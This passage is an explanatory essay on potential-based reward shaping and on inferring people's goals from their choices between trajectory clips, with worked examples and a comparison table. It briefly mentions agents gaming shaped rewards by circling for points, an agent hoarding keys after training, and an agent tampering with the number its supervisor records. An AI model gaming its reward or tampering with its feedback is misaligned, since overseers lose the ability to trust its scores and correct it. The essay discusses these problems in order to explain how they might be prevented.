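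Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to reward progress without this side effect. The developers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight that training gives to a reward one step later. If γ is 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in metres. The bicycle then gains 40 points on the first half of its lap and loses 40 on the second, so circling earns nothing.

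The same cancellation happens on any route. With γ equal to 1, the bonuses along a path from s₀ to s₃ add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Such a sum is called telescoping because everything except the two ends cancels. With γ below 1, the total bonus over an endless run is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policies are best.

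Leaving γ out of the formula would bring the loophole back. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10, then returns. If the bonus were just the change in potential, the agent would gain 10 points on the first move and lose 10 on the second, but the loss would count as only 9 because it comes a step later. The agent would gain a point on every round trip. With the correct formula, the agent gains only 9 points on the first move, and the return cancels them.

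*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a presentation of the result, simplifies the bicycle problem to a short road. The first three steps forward each lose a point, and the fourth reaches the goal and earns 100. The table compares a bonus of 3 for each of the first three steps with a potential that rises by 3 at each.

| Behaviour | Original reward | Bonus for steps forward | Potential-based bonus |
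|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With the ordinary bonus, the agent can collect points forever by going back and forth. The potential-based bonus subtracts 3 points for the step back, so the detour lowers the agent's score by as much as it did originally.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other kind of change to the reward can make a worse policy score best in some environment.

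A potential-based bonus would also avoid the problem in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, where the faulty reward gave the agent points for staying in the middle state. The agent would receive about 18.6 points, the difference in value between the first two states, for reaching the middle state and nothing for staying there. It would lose its entire bonus by the time it returned to the first state. As Klassen points out, a good estimate of value makes a good potential, so developers could still use what they know about useful means.

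In practice, many developers use bonuses that lack the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses, while tests of potential-based bonuses have typically used grid worlds or other small systems.

The guarantee also covers only which policies score best under the reward. If the original reward was wrong, shaping preserves the mistake. Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn to pursue something else, as the key-collecting agent did when it hoarded keys after training. An agent might even become fixated on its feedback, such as the number its supervisor records. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that this could happen without any error in the reward, because an agent that tampers with the recorded number can score well under any reward function.

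An organization can imitate potential-based shaping by paying for net change. If the officials in Hanoi had paid residents for each fall in the number of living rats and charged them for each rise, anyone who bred ten rats and killed them would have earned nothing. But the officials counted tails because they couldn't count living rats. People can also leave before they have to pay the charge, whereas the agent on the bicycle can't quit and keep its points.

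### Finding out what people want for its own sake

Shaping protects a reward that the developers already have. Developers who infer the reward from people's choices first have to work out which choices reflect ends and which reflect means. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose learning the two together. Their method scores each clip of an agent's behaviour as

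score = rewards within the clip + V(final state)

where V is the future reward that the person expects from the point at which the clip ends. If a chess player prefers a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, the method can attribute the preference to V and still learn that the player only wants to win.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method can recover a person's goals even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The proof's two main assumptions are that some reward function expresses what the person wants, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

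They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them wrongly believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. The method recovered the same goal from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, but real people may not.

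Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place. Suppose one clip contains 2 points of reward and ends where the person expects 10 more, while another contains 3 and ends where the person expects none. The person will usually prefer the first clip, by 12 points to 3, even though less of what they want happens in it. If both clips ended where the person expects 10 more, the totals would be 12 and 13, and the choice would depend only on what happened during the clips.

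We can use the same trick on a trustee of the food bank by asking which they would choose if parcels and vouchers cost the same and left equally few households hungry. The answer would show whether the trustee wants something besides relief from hunger, though people don't always answer such questions honestly.

Marklund and colleagues suspect that perfectly separating ends from means may be too difficult. Better feedback improves only the reward, so developers still have to examine what the agent has learned. They can also train it in more varied surroundings, although this may encourage it to seek approval instead. For teams of agents, developers can borrow a remedy from organizations and make one member responsible for the safety of the whole system.

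Developers can also return to a version of the agent saved before the unwanted behaviour appeared and train it differently from there. Organizations can't do this with people. The food bank can explain to a volunteer who has come to revere its rule what the rule is for, or move that volunteer to the vans, but it can't return the volunteer to how they were before the attachment grew over the years.
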